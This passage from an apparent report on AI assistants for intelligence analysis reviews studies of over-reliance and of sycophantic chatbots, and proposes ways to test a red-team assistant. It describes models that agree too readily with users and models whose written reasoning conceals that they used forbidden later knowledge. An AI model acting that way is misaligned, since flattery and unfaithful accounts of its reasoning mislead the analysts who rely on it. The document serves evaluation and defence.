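In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates its influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. Participants opened the chatbot on only 53 per cent of the questions it would get wrong. If it affected their answers only when they opened it, it lowered accuracy in those cases by about 27 percentage points.

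Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Pay and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent, and these people also followed correct advice slightly more often. But they were also much more accurate without the chatbot. When it gave a wrong answer, their accuracy was 19 percentage points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points for people who received neither pay nor feedback. The comparison is rough because the unaided figures come from one question per person, but it provides no evidence that pay and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

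Deadlines worsened the problem in the second experiment, which had 485 participants. With 30 seconds per question, people working alone answered 33 per cent correctly. Those who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71 per cent correctly when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong.

Assistants can still be worth using. If people relied on a chatbot as they did in the first experiment, it would improve their average accuracy as long as it was right more than 36 per cent of the time. A chatbot that was right nine times in ten would raise their accuracy from 46 per cent alone to about 67 per cent.

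The remaining tenth is dangerous for an intelligence service because everyone who uses the assistant gets the same bad advice on the same questions. If three analysts worked separately and behaved like the participants in the first experiment, all three would be wrong on a given question 16 per cent of the time without the chatbot, and 32 per cent of the time if the chatbot was wrong. An assistant can therefore make each analyst more accurate on average and still double the chance that they are all wrong on the questions it gets wrong.

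The participants were not intelligence analysts, and the puzzles took minutes. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, and people who trusted AI more followed it more often. Analysts may do better than the average participant, but they seldom get the immediate feedback that helped in the third experiment. They may wait years to learn whether a judgement was right, or never find out.

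### Growing surer without learning anything

A chatbot can mislead people without giving them a wrong answer. In the Princeton number puzzle described earlier, every sequence was supposed to fit the hidden rule, yet few people who used the default chatbot found it. Batista and Griffiths also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely their guess was to be right, and compared the first round with the third:

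| Source of the number sequences | Change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Chatbot told to confirm the guess | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot | +5.4 points |
| Chatbot told to contradict the guess | −20.6 points |
| Random list | −56.8 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule most often but lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate, since seven in ten of them were still wrong. About 16 per cent of them left before the end, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group. If those who left were struggling, the group's success rate of 29.5 per cent is too high. Even if everyone who left had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule, four times the rate with the default chatbot.

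In their Science study of 11 systems, Myra Cheng and colleagues examined personal conflicts. According to Batista and Griffiths, affirming answers left people less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. Nobody has shown that this carries over to professional disputes. If it does, an assistant that affirmed the CIA's view of the aluminium tubes could have made the agency's analysts even less inclined to work with the Department of Energy's experts.

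Users are also poor at noticing when a chatbot agrees with them too readily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They said the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas, but most did not notice that the other was too agreeable. Five saw slight differences and attributed them to things like formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. An agency therefore cannot rely on its analysts to tell it whether their assistant is sycophantic.

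### Trials of machine dissent

Objections might correct people whom agreement has misled. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member recorded a prediction and then saw one from an AI model, and the group discussed the case before voting.

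The researchers had deliberately trained the AI model on biased data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. It was 66 per cent accurate overall but only 48 per cent accurate for those defendants. In most groups, a GPT-3.5 chatbot acted as devil's advocate against either the group's majority or the AI model's prediction. It either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

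Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the AI model throughout the discussion significantly improved the groups' decisions. If groups were otherwise right about 60 per cent of the time, the gain was equivalent to roughly seven percentage points. This evidence is weak, because with four versions to compare, chance alone could produce at least one result that strong up to 18 per cent of the time. The improvement also came mainly on familiar types of case. Groups most needed help with types of defendant the AI model had not been trained on, and there this version had no reliable effect. It had the model's prediction but no information about how the researchers had trained the model, so it could not explain why the prediction deserved less trust.

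Arguing against the majority had no significant effect, which is discouraging for a red-team assistant meant to challenge an office's prevailing hypothesis. People may find it easier to give up a machine's opinion than their own. GPT-3.5 also argued poorly by current standards. Some participants decided to ignore it when it repeated itself ("Let the devil dance by its own"), and made fun of it when it kept asking about facts that nobody had. Yet the groups with the most successful advocate rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than groups with no advocate did. Relying on satisfaction surveys might therefore have led a manager to remove the only version that worked.

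Later trials looked at groups in which some members had more power than others. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* reports that its machine advocate had a subtle effect on decisions. It hypothesizes that moderate criticism improves a group's thinking, while too much overloads people and makes them stop using the tool.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of helping a junior member who disagrees with the majority. In one, GPT-4o produced its own arguments against the majority. In the other, the junior member could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and presented as its own. GPT-4o's own arguments broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. The relayed objections protected the dissenter's identity but often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied.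 An agency that wants to protect dissenting analysts should therefore not assume they will welcome an assistant speaking for them.

The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, published in November 2026. In the study, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to combine what its members knew. Israel was in a similar situation in 2023, when the official devil's advocate and the sergeant in Unit 8200 each had part of the case for a warning.

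GPT-5 followed the conversation in two thirds of the groups. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging favourite, but it had no information of its own about the candidates. All three members chose the right candidate in 33 per cent of the groups without it and 57 per cent of those with it. The result was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

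People therefore did change their minds in the right direction, but the devil's advocate was only one of three aids, so its separate effect is unknown. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and the researchers counted a choice as correct only if it was unanimous. Some of the improvement may have come from people agreeing more readily, and an intelligence service should not want agreement for its own sake. Group members began with different favourites, whereas in a consensus error nearly everyone begins with the same one. Chiang's trial of arguments against the majority is closer to that situation, and it found no significant benefit.

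### How one screen can produce both failures

The habit of keeping the current view unless something forces a change can lead analysts both to accept an assistant's agreeable answers and to dismiss its routine objections. They trust the assistant too much in the first case and too little in the second.

A hypothetical assistant puts a summary at the top of every answer and a box headed "Alternative view" at the bottom. One summary in twenty contains a serious error, which the box below it identifies. Checking a summary takes half an hour, and so does following up an objection, so an analyst who did both for twenty answers would take twenty hours to find one error. An analyst who accepted every summary and skipped every box would be right nineteen times and finish much sooner. Experience would seem to justify the shortcut, and the analyst might not learn of the one error for years.

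The box is easy to skip because it appears whether or not anything is wrong. An assistant that objected only when it had found a specific weakness would interrupt less often, and its interruptions would be more informative.

People sometimes accept an answer from a machine that contradicts them. In the first Wharton experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 93 per cent of the time, although the questions were designed to make a different answer feel right. One likely reason is that anyone can check the price of a ball in a few seconds, whereas an analyst cannot quickly check a claim that Egypt might fight a limited war. Users may reject even a technical correction if they have a theory that seems to answer it. *Invisible Saboteurs* describes a participant who relied too little on its less sycophantic chatbot, wrongly thinking that a model could not be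 overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns) because it used only six features.

A red-team assistant should therefore support its objection with evidence the analyst can check in minutes. An analyst can easily dismiss "Consider whether the tubes are for rockets," but a table comparing the tubes' dimensions with those of Iraq's existing rocket is harder to ignore because the analyst has to explain the match.

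### Safeguards in the interface

Feedback has the most direct experimental support of the safeguards considered here, although Shaw and Nave combined it with pay and cannot say which of the two helped. An agency could give analysts practice cases with known answers, let the assistant make some mistakes, and immediately tell the analysts which mistakes they had missed. People who received pay and feedback in the experiment still followed most of the wrong answers, so such training would reduce over-reliance without ending it.

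If analysts recorded their own judgement before seeing the assistant's, the record would show how far the assistant moves them. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, the assistant suggests 70, and the analyst's final estimate is 60. The analyst has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the assistant's estimate, or 75 per cent of the way. If analysts move just as far when the assistant is wrong as when it is right, they are not telling good advice from bad.

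Participants in both Chiang's trial and the November 2026 trial recorded a choice before the discussion. The groups without a machine advocate did too, so neither trial shows whether recording a choice first helps. It could even backfire if people feel committed to what they have written. The assistant should not have access to the recorded judgement, since models tend to shift towards a view that the user has stated.

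Before opening the chatbot, the analyst in the case of the Chinese ship could have written down what the manifest alone showed. If the analyst had written "unclear", later readers would have seen that the nuclear claim came from the chatbot.

Showing original sources would let a reviewer compare each claim with the manifest line or intercept behind it. Links are not enough when an assistant combines documents, because a manifest and an intercept can both be accurate while the inference that connects them is wrong. The assistant should therefore state that inference separately. Citations can also make a paragraph look checked when nobody has opened them. For a report that could lead to the use of force, an agency could require a second person to read the decisive documents before anyone sends it. Some recipients will lack clearance to see the intercepts and will have to rely on that person's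 check.

**Marking machine-written passages**, which Pfaff also recommends, would have shown the officials at once what they discovered only shortly before the boarding. But a general label such as "AI-assisted" would soon appear on almost every paper, and readers would learn to ignore it as they would the "Alternative view" box. It would also fail to distinguish the analyst's use of AI to put a sound finding into the standard format, which is mostly harmless, from the use of AI to identify the cargo, which created the error. A more useful label would mark each conclusion that a machine had reached and show whether a named person had checked it against the sources. The label would have to stay with the conclusion whenever someone copied it into another report, because the next reader might otherwise take it for an analyst's own judgement.

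## How to test a red-team assistant

An agency choosing a red-team assistant needs evidence of how that product, with its own instructions and documents, performs on work like the agency's own. Results for other models are only a rough guide. Five kinds of test can supply this evidence: a framing test, files with planted flaws, historical replay, invented cases and live forecasts. A useless assistant can score well on any one of them, so the agency should run several.

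Every set of test files should include controls in which the prevailing view is right. Otherwise, an assistant that contradicted everything would do well on October 1973 and on Iraq's nuclear programme, because the prevailing view was wrong both times. The spring of 1973 is a good control, since Israeli military intelligence correctly predicted that Egypt would not attack. The 2002 estimate also contains one, because the agencies were right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range. A good assistant might criticise how analysts reached these conclusions, but it should not persuade anyone to abandon them.

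### The framing test

In a framing test, testers give the assistant the same evidence under different stated beliefs and measure how far its conclusion moves. They might write three cover notes for one set of reports on a troop movement: one neutral, one stating that the office expects an exercise, and one stating that it expects an attack. A fourth version should put the belief in last month's assessment instead of the note, because models may follow a view in the documents as readily as one from the user. For each version, the assistant gives a probability of attack and lists the evidence against each explanation.

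The same prompt can produce different answers, so testers have to repeat each version. *Intelligence Without Integrity*, the study of invented hospital mergers, used 30 runs per instruction for most of its models. Suppose the average probability of attack is 40 per cent with the neutral note, 28 per cent when the office expects an exercise and 55 per cent when it expects an attack. If averages from repeated batches with the neutral note differ by only two or three points, chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point difference between the two stated beliefs.

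Whoever scores the answers should not know which note produced them. In the hospital study, the researchers removed every sign of the model and the instruction before GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions. A research assistant then coded 46 of the responses independently, and the effect sizes matched in more than 97 per cent of cases.

An assistant that answered "40 per cent" to every question would pass this test, so stable answers are of little use unless they are also accurate. A red-team assistant's job is to argue against whatever the office believes, so its arguments should change with the cover note, but its own probability and its list of evidence should not. Testers need to ask for the probability and the list separately from the argument. The note should also state that the office has seen no other reports, because otherwise the assistant could reasonably treat the office's belief as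 evidence.

### Planted flaws

Testers can also take a finished assessment with its source reports, check that it is sound, and make copies, some with one flaw each and others with none as controls. In one flawed copy, a single agent's story arrives twice, once directly and once through an allied service that does not name its source. Another leaves out the caveat that a claim is unconfirmed. In others, testers might change "likely" to "very likely" or put a recent date on an old satellite image.

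The test measures the share of flaws the assistant finds and the share of clean copies it objects to. Testers should decide beforehand what counts as finding a flaw. The objection "These sources may not be independent" applies to almost any file, so it should count only if the assistant names the two reports that share a source.

Testers should report results separately for each type of flaw, because some are much harder to find. An assistant can catch a dropped caveat by comparing the assessment with one report, but it can catch a duplicated source only by comparing reports with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, the RAND researchers Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues recommend extending their benchmark to claims that span several documents, which would bring it closer to the task of finding duplicated sources.

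Planted flaws can make an assistant look better than it is. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, but a consensus error is one that nearly everyone has overlooked. An assistant that finds every duplicated source might still accept the assumption that Egypt would wait for bombers. Editing can also leave traces, such as a gap in the paragraph numbers, so testers should make harmless edits to the control copies too. The "sound" file may contain a real flaw that its authors missed, so someone should read each apparent false alarm before counting it against the assistant.

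### Historical replay and leakage

Historical replay tests a system on the evidence available before a past event. For the 1973 war, testers could give the assistant each day's reports from 25 September to 6 October and ask every evening for the probability of war. By 5 October, most of Israel's senior specialists expected war, so a useful assistant should rate war as likely before then.

The obstacle to testing a model on past cases is leakage, which occurs when its training data includes how a case turned out. Any current model was trained on accounts of the Yom Kippur War and of Iraq's lack of weapons of mass destruction. It can give the right answer without using the intelligence reports in the test, so a right answer doesn't show that it can analyze them.

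Telling the model to forget does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 477 forecasting questions to nine models. The outcomes of some questions were known before the models' training data ended, and the others only afterwards. The models did better on the first group. When the researchers told them to use only what people knew before January 2023, the gap shrank by 48 per cent. On questions about politics and geopolitics, it shrank by only a third.

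A comparison of two models makes it unlikely that the later questions were simply harder. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average error score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204 on the same questions. On questions settled after both models' training data ended, their scores were similar.

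Leakage can also come from the test itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100. Choosing a case from a list of famous surprises gives away the answer in a similar way, which is another reason to include controls.

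Search tools can also leak later knowledge into a test. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages supposedly published before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no political meaning until 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another was probably old, but a search engine that had learned from later events ranked it highly. An agency's search tool could similarly rank a report on rocket casings first in a search for aluminium tubes because later writing connects the two. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older search model, or one that only counts words, and accept that it may find less.

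A developer's stated cutoff date can also be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found signs that one version of GPT-4o knew about a November 2023 meeting, although its stated cutoff was October 2023. The safe date to use is the day the developer released the model.

### Disguises, period models and unpublished files

One remedy is to disguise the case, as Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) did in *SocietyBench* with five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. They replaced every name and moved all the dates in an event by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three other models then tried to identify each event, and the researchers released it only if none could confidently name it. Restoring the real names and dates raised the tested models' scores for probability by an average of one point out of 100.

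That result is encouraging but has two possible explanations. The models may have had little useful memory of the events, or they may have recognised the events despite the disguise, in which case restoring the names would add nothing. The attempts to identify the events make the second explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

Disguise failed in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of financial news in which commercial models identified the masked company in 62 to 74 per cent of cases, against a baseline of 28 per cent. Recognising a company is different from remembering what its shares did next, and other results in the study suggest that recognition did not drive the models' predictions. With a famous war, however, a model that recognises the case will also have learned the outcome from its training data.

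*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a stricter check for company news. After masking a text, the researchers tell a model to use all its knowledge to guess the company and the date, even if unsure. They accept the text only if both guesses are wrong. Few masked accounts of the October 1973 war would pass, because a canal, a holy day, an army of reservists and two allied attackers are enough to identify it. But removing the canal would also remove one reason why analysts doubted that Egypt could attack.

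A cleaner remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the event. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one from books and other documents published between 1700 and 1913, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. They had to remove library stamps and web addresses added by later archivists, and they restricted the answers used in its final training to words from the old texts. Such precautions are necessary because later information can leak into the model. Luo and colleagues report that another team's model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936.

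These models are much weaker than a modern assistant. The 1913 model answered 43 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a smaller modern model. Luo and colleagues list earlier projects, including one family of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963 and others with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. The later models could be tried on Iraq. The nearest model for 1973 has a cutoff of 1963, before the Six-Day War, and is a small model of a type that does not write answers. *DatedGPT* (2026) offers twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and the one that ends in 2022 could be tried on the Hamas attack of October 2023.

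*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. If a weak model without hindsight notices that Iraq's tubes matched those used in its rockets, the evidence was probably sufficient and a stronger assistant could have noticed too. If the weak model fails, the agency learns almost nothing about the product it wants to buy.

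Unpublished files are an intelligence service's most practical source of test cases whose answers the model doesn't already know. The outcomes must also be obscure, because a model can know the outcome of a war without having seen any classified report about it. Agencies have archives of routine assessments, for example of whether a factory would open or a minor official would lose his post, and some of the answers never became public. Testers should run these cases on a system that does not pass them back to the supplier for training, and check that nobody used the same archive to tune the assistant. The drawback is that small questions seldom involve the shared, long-held beliefs behind a major failure.

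An agency can also measure leakage instead of trying to remove it, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes for financial forecasts. In a crude version, testers would give the assistant only the question, without the reports. If the assistant still predicts the outcome confidently, they should discard the case.

### Evidence chosen with hindsight

A replay can mislead even if the model has no memory of the event, because post-mortems select the evidence that turned out to matter. A file built from the WMD Commission's report would contain the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, the doubts about Curveball and the doubling of satellite coverage. Analysts in 2002 had to find these facts among thousands of others, and some analysts never saw them.

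Suppose ten reports pointed to war and 990 did not. If a replay contains those ten and only thirty of the others, one report in four points to war, compared with one in a hundred in the original stream. An assistant that only counts warning signs would do well in the replay and badly in practice.

The hypothesis benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, has this limitation too. An AI agent checked that the facts left in each case did not reveal the answer, and human experts approved 92 per cent of a sample of 60 cases. But the facts still came largely from documents written by people who already knew their conclusions, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim to have recovered what investigators knew at the time. An agency with complete archives can do better by replaying everything that reached an office during a given fortnight, including the irrelevant reports. It should also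 replay quiet fortnights.

### Invented cases

In an invented case, testers decide what is true and then write the reports. No model can remember the outcome, and testers can calculate the right answer. Suppose a fictional country has a factory that may be making missiles. The background material implies odds of 1 to 9, or 10 per cent. An order for special steel is three times as likely if the factory makes missiles, and so are convoys at night. A third report repeats the story about the steel in different words and adds nothing. If the steel and the convoys are independent evidence, the correct odds are 1/9 × 3 × 3, or even. A wrong answer can then suggest what the assistant did wrong:

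| Assistant's probability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 50% | It weighed the evidence correctly |
| 75% | It counted the steel report twice |
| 90% | It ignored the starting odds |
| 25% | It overlooked the convoys |

If testers let the assistant request further reports, they can score its search as well as its answer. In the number puzzle used by Jhaveri and colleagues, the opening numbers always fitted four different rules, so a model could not identify the right one without testing. An invented file should likewise fit several explanations at first. The search score is the share of requests that could contradict the assistant's current explanation.

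Partial credit helps distinguish a careless answer from an incomplete one. In the hospital study, a competent standard analysis that missed the gradual rise in prices would find an effect of about 2 per cent, roughly half the true figure. The researchers scored answers out of nine, with up to three points each for the method, the size of the effect and the departments identified as affected.

Invented cases tend to be too tidy. They rarely include a strange detail without a purpose, so an assistant can do well by treating every strange detail as a clue. Real reports contain many oddities that mean nothing. If a language model wrote the case, a related model may also find its logic unusually easy to follow. Testers can reduce these problems by mixing the invented reports with disguised routine ones and by making the dull explanation correct in most cases.

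### Live forecasts

Live forecasts avoid leakage because the event has not happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes a test in which models forecast American economic figures before their official release. An intelligence office could do the same with its own questions. It would record its probability before and after hearing the assistant's objections, along with the evidence and exactly what would count as a yes. It would later compare the two estimates with what happened.

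The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose an objection leads the office to raise the chance of an attack from 10 to 30 per cent. The office's score improves from 0.81 to 0.49 if the attack happens and worsens from 0.01 to 0.09 if it does not. Such changes improve the average score only if attacks follow more than one time in five.

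Brier scores give little credit for foreseeing rare disasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions in which half the events have an even chance of happening and half have a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who is only moderately good at the even-chance questions and has no skill on the rare ones scores about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better. An agency worried about surprise attacks should therefore report scores for rare and common events separately.

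Good calibration can be equally uninformative. If war breaks out in one border crisis out of twenty, an assistant that answers "5 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes one crisis from another.

Forecasts about the same crisis also tend to succeed or fail together. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 turning points in its first days, gave the models only the news published up to each one, and asked 42 questions that later events could settle. This largely prevents the models from remembering the outcome. But the questions all concern one war, so a model that correctly guessed the war's general course could get many of them right. The researchers also chose the turning points in hindsight, which a live test would not allow. They present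 the work as a record of how models reasoned, not a forecasting benchmark.

The main drawback of live testing is that it takes a long time. An office can get results within a year from questions about next month's troop movements, but it may wait decades for another case like October 1973. The assistant may also copy the office's own estimate or a public prediction market. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving forecasters the existing human estimate and scoring only how much they improve on it.

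### How many objections are worth reading

Whatever the source of the test files, the agency has to work out what the results would mean for analysts' workload. Suppose an office produces 200 assessments, 20 of them wrong, and its assistant objects to 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones.

| | Wrong assessments (20) | Right assessments (180) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
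| Assistant objects | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Assistant does not object | 6 | 144 | 150 |

Of the 50 objections, 14 (28 per cent) are sound. An assistant that always objected would catch all 20 errors, but only 10 per cent of its objections would be sound. That is the share of assessments that are wrong, so a reader would find errors at the same rate by picking papers at random.

If analysts need three hours to follow up an objection, they will spend 150 hours on the first assistant's objections, or about 11 hours for each error found. Objections from the assistant that always objects will take 600 hours, or 30 hours for each error. The first assistant's silence is also informative, because only 6 (4 per cent) of the 150 assessments it passes are wrong. Analysts should still not treat silence as approval, since those six are nearly a third of all the errors.

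The share of an assistant's objections that are sound depends heavily on how common errors are. A test set in which half the files are flawed is convenient, but on it the same assistant's objections would be sound 78 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in an office where only 5 per cent of assessments are wrong. A supplier could truthfully quote the 78 per cent. The agency should therefore ask how often the assistant objects to flawed assessments (70 per cent) and to sound ones (20 per cent), and do the calculation with its own estimate of how often it is wrong.

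Small tests also leave the rates uncertain. If an assistant catches 14 of 20 flaws, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent.

### Why written reasoning is not enough

An assistant's written reasoning can look sound but leave out what actually produced the answer. Testers who skip some of this work and rely on that reasoning may wrongly conclude that the assistant weighed each report carefully.

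Li, Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they told models to ignore later events. In models trained to reason, 98.8 per cent of the written reasoning did not refer to anything after the permitted date. Yet these models seem to have drawn on the later events more than other models did. Their average error score was 0.097 lower on the earlier questions than on the later ones, compared with 0.067 for the other models. An assistant could therefore produce an impeccable argument about Egypt's intentions in 1973 and still have reached its conclusion because it knew about the war.

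Testers can check the reason an assistant gives by changing the evidence. If the assistant attributes its warning to the evacuation of Soviet families, testers can remove that report and run the case again. If the probability falls sharply, the report probably mattered. If it barely moves, the assistant may have relied on something else, or the remaining reports may have been enough. Removing those too would help show which. If the assistant still predicts war from an almost empty file, the cause is probably leakage.

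### Scoring against Directive 203

American agencies have standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, so an obvious test is whether an assistant's work meets them. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, turned two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards into requirements for an experiment. The first standard is to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. An assistant summarising a surveillance report should state that the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a street before it calls the driving evasive. It should also cite a source for that interpretation, and revise its conclusion if a later report shows that someone else was driving. The second standard is to analyse alternatives, which requires the assistant to name an alternative and explain why it is less convincing.

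These requirements are easy to turn into tests. Testers can open the citations, insert the report about the other driver, and see what changes. Public work on the subject has not gone much further. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* contains no results. It is a research question from an Air Force intelligence unit about how to verify that a model is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources.

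The closest experiments come from cybersecurity. A 2026 review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, describes a benchmark that follows analysts' real work through three stages: sorting 488 articles, searching further and drafting a report. The models sorted articles adequately, but none drafted reports that analysts would accept on complex questions of who was responsible. The models tested included GPT-4-class ones, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The benchmark, *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), uses GPT-4o to score passages for relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution. None of these criteria covers alternatives, which a red-team assistant is meant to supply.

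Automatic scores based on shared wording are worse. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) reports that they gave misleading results in intelligence analysis. Such scores mislead because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as in "Iraq has restarted its programme" and "Iraq has not restarted its programme".

Human scoring has problems too. ODNI has a rating scale for the directive, and a third rater checks the quality of the ratings. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) says the scale reflects decades of accumulated wisdom but warns that a good rating scale is difficult to construct. Individual raters using such criteria often disagree, so at least three should score each paper separately and the agency should average their scores. Scores can also bunch together. Zhong and colleagues found that ratings on a five-point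 scale differed by less than one point between their models, while comparing answers in pairs separated the models clearly. Asking raters which of two critiques is better is therefore a good way to choose between assistants, provided that raters see each pair in both orders, but it cannot show whether the better assistant is good enough.

An assessment can get a perfect score against the directive and still be wrong, because an office can describe its sources, state its assumptions and discuss an alternative, yet choose the wrong explanation. The score is best used to reject an assistant whose work nobody could check.

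### A randomised trial with analysts

None of the tests above measures whether analysts do better work with the assistant. Most of the completed trials with users involved students or online volunteers, so an agency would need to run its own. It could randomly assign working analysts to use no assistant, an ordinary assistant or a red-team assistant. Both assistants should use the same model and documents and differ only in their instructions. Without the ordinary assistant, the agency could not tell whether an improvement came from the dissent or from faster searching.

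All the analysts would review the same kinds of file under the same realistic deadline. They would record a judgement before opening the assistant and another at the end. Some files would contain a planted flaw and others would be clean. People who do not know which group an analyst belonged to would score four things:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of flaws that analysts name, and share of clean files they leave alone |
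| Calibration | How closely their probabilities match the correct answers |
| Changes of mind | Moves from wrong to right, and from right to wrong |
| Time | Minutes to a final judgement |

Suppose that analysts with the ordinary assistant find 30 per cent of the flaws, and the agency wants to know whether the red-team version raises this to 50 per cent. If each analyst reviews one flawed file, the number needed in each group is

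n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.3 and 0.5, n is about 93, or 279 analysts in the three groups. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size (its power). The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions.

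Detecting a smaller rise, from 30 to 40 per cent, would take about 356 people per group. A trial with 25 analysts per group, like the British trial of ACH, would detect a rise from 30 to 50 per cent only about three times in ten, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence of no effect. The figure of 93 per group also assumes that the agency names one main comparison in advance. If it gives equal weight to all three comparisons between the groups, it needs about 124 per group.

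Few agencies can spare 279 analysts, but each analyst can review several files. An analyst's results are correlated across files, because a careful reader tends to find more flaws in every file. If the correlation is 0.3, six flawed files from one analyst provide as much information as 2.4 files from different analysts, and 39 analysts per group would be enough. The files should come from a large pool. If everyone reviews the same six, the trial only shows how the assistant performs on those six flaws, however many people take part.

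The changes of mind matter most in deciding whether to adopt the assistant. Suppose that it leads analysts to correct 30 per cent of wrong assessments and to abandon 5 per cent of right ones. If one assessment in ten is wrong, then among 1,000 assessments analysts would correct 30 wrong ones and abandon 45 right ones. If both kinds of change count equally, the assistant would do more good than harm only if analysts abandoned fewer than about 3.3 per cent of the right ones. An agency might accept a worse ratio if missed attacks do far more harm than false alarms, but it should choose that ratio before it sees the results.

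Time can also change the decision. If analysts take 90 minutes with the red-team assistant and 60 without it, an office with fixed hours will produce a third fewer assessments. The office may then use the assistant only for judgements that could lead to war or cannot easily be reversed.

A trial on this scale is too expensive to repeat whenever a supplier updates its model, but the agency can afford to repeat the framing test and the planted-flaw test each time, with new files. A marked change in the results of either test would be a reason to suspend the assistant until the agency has tested it with analysts again.
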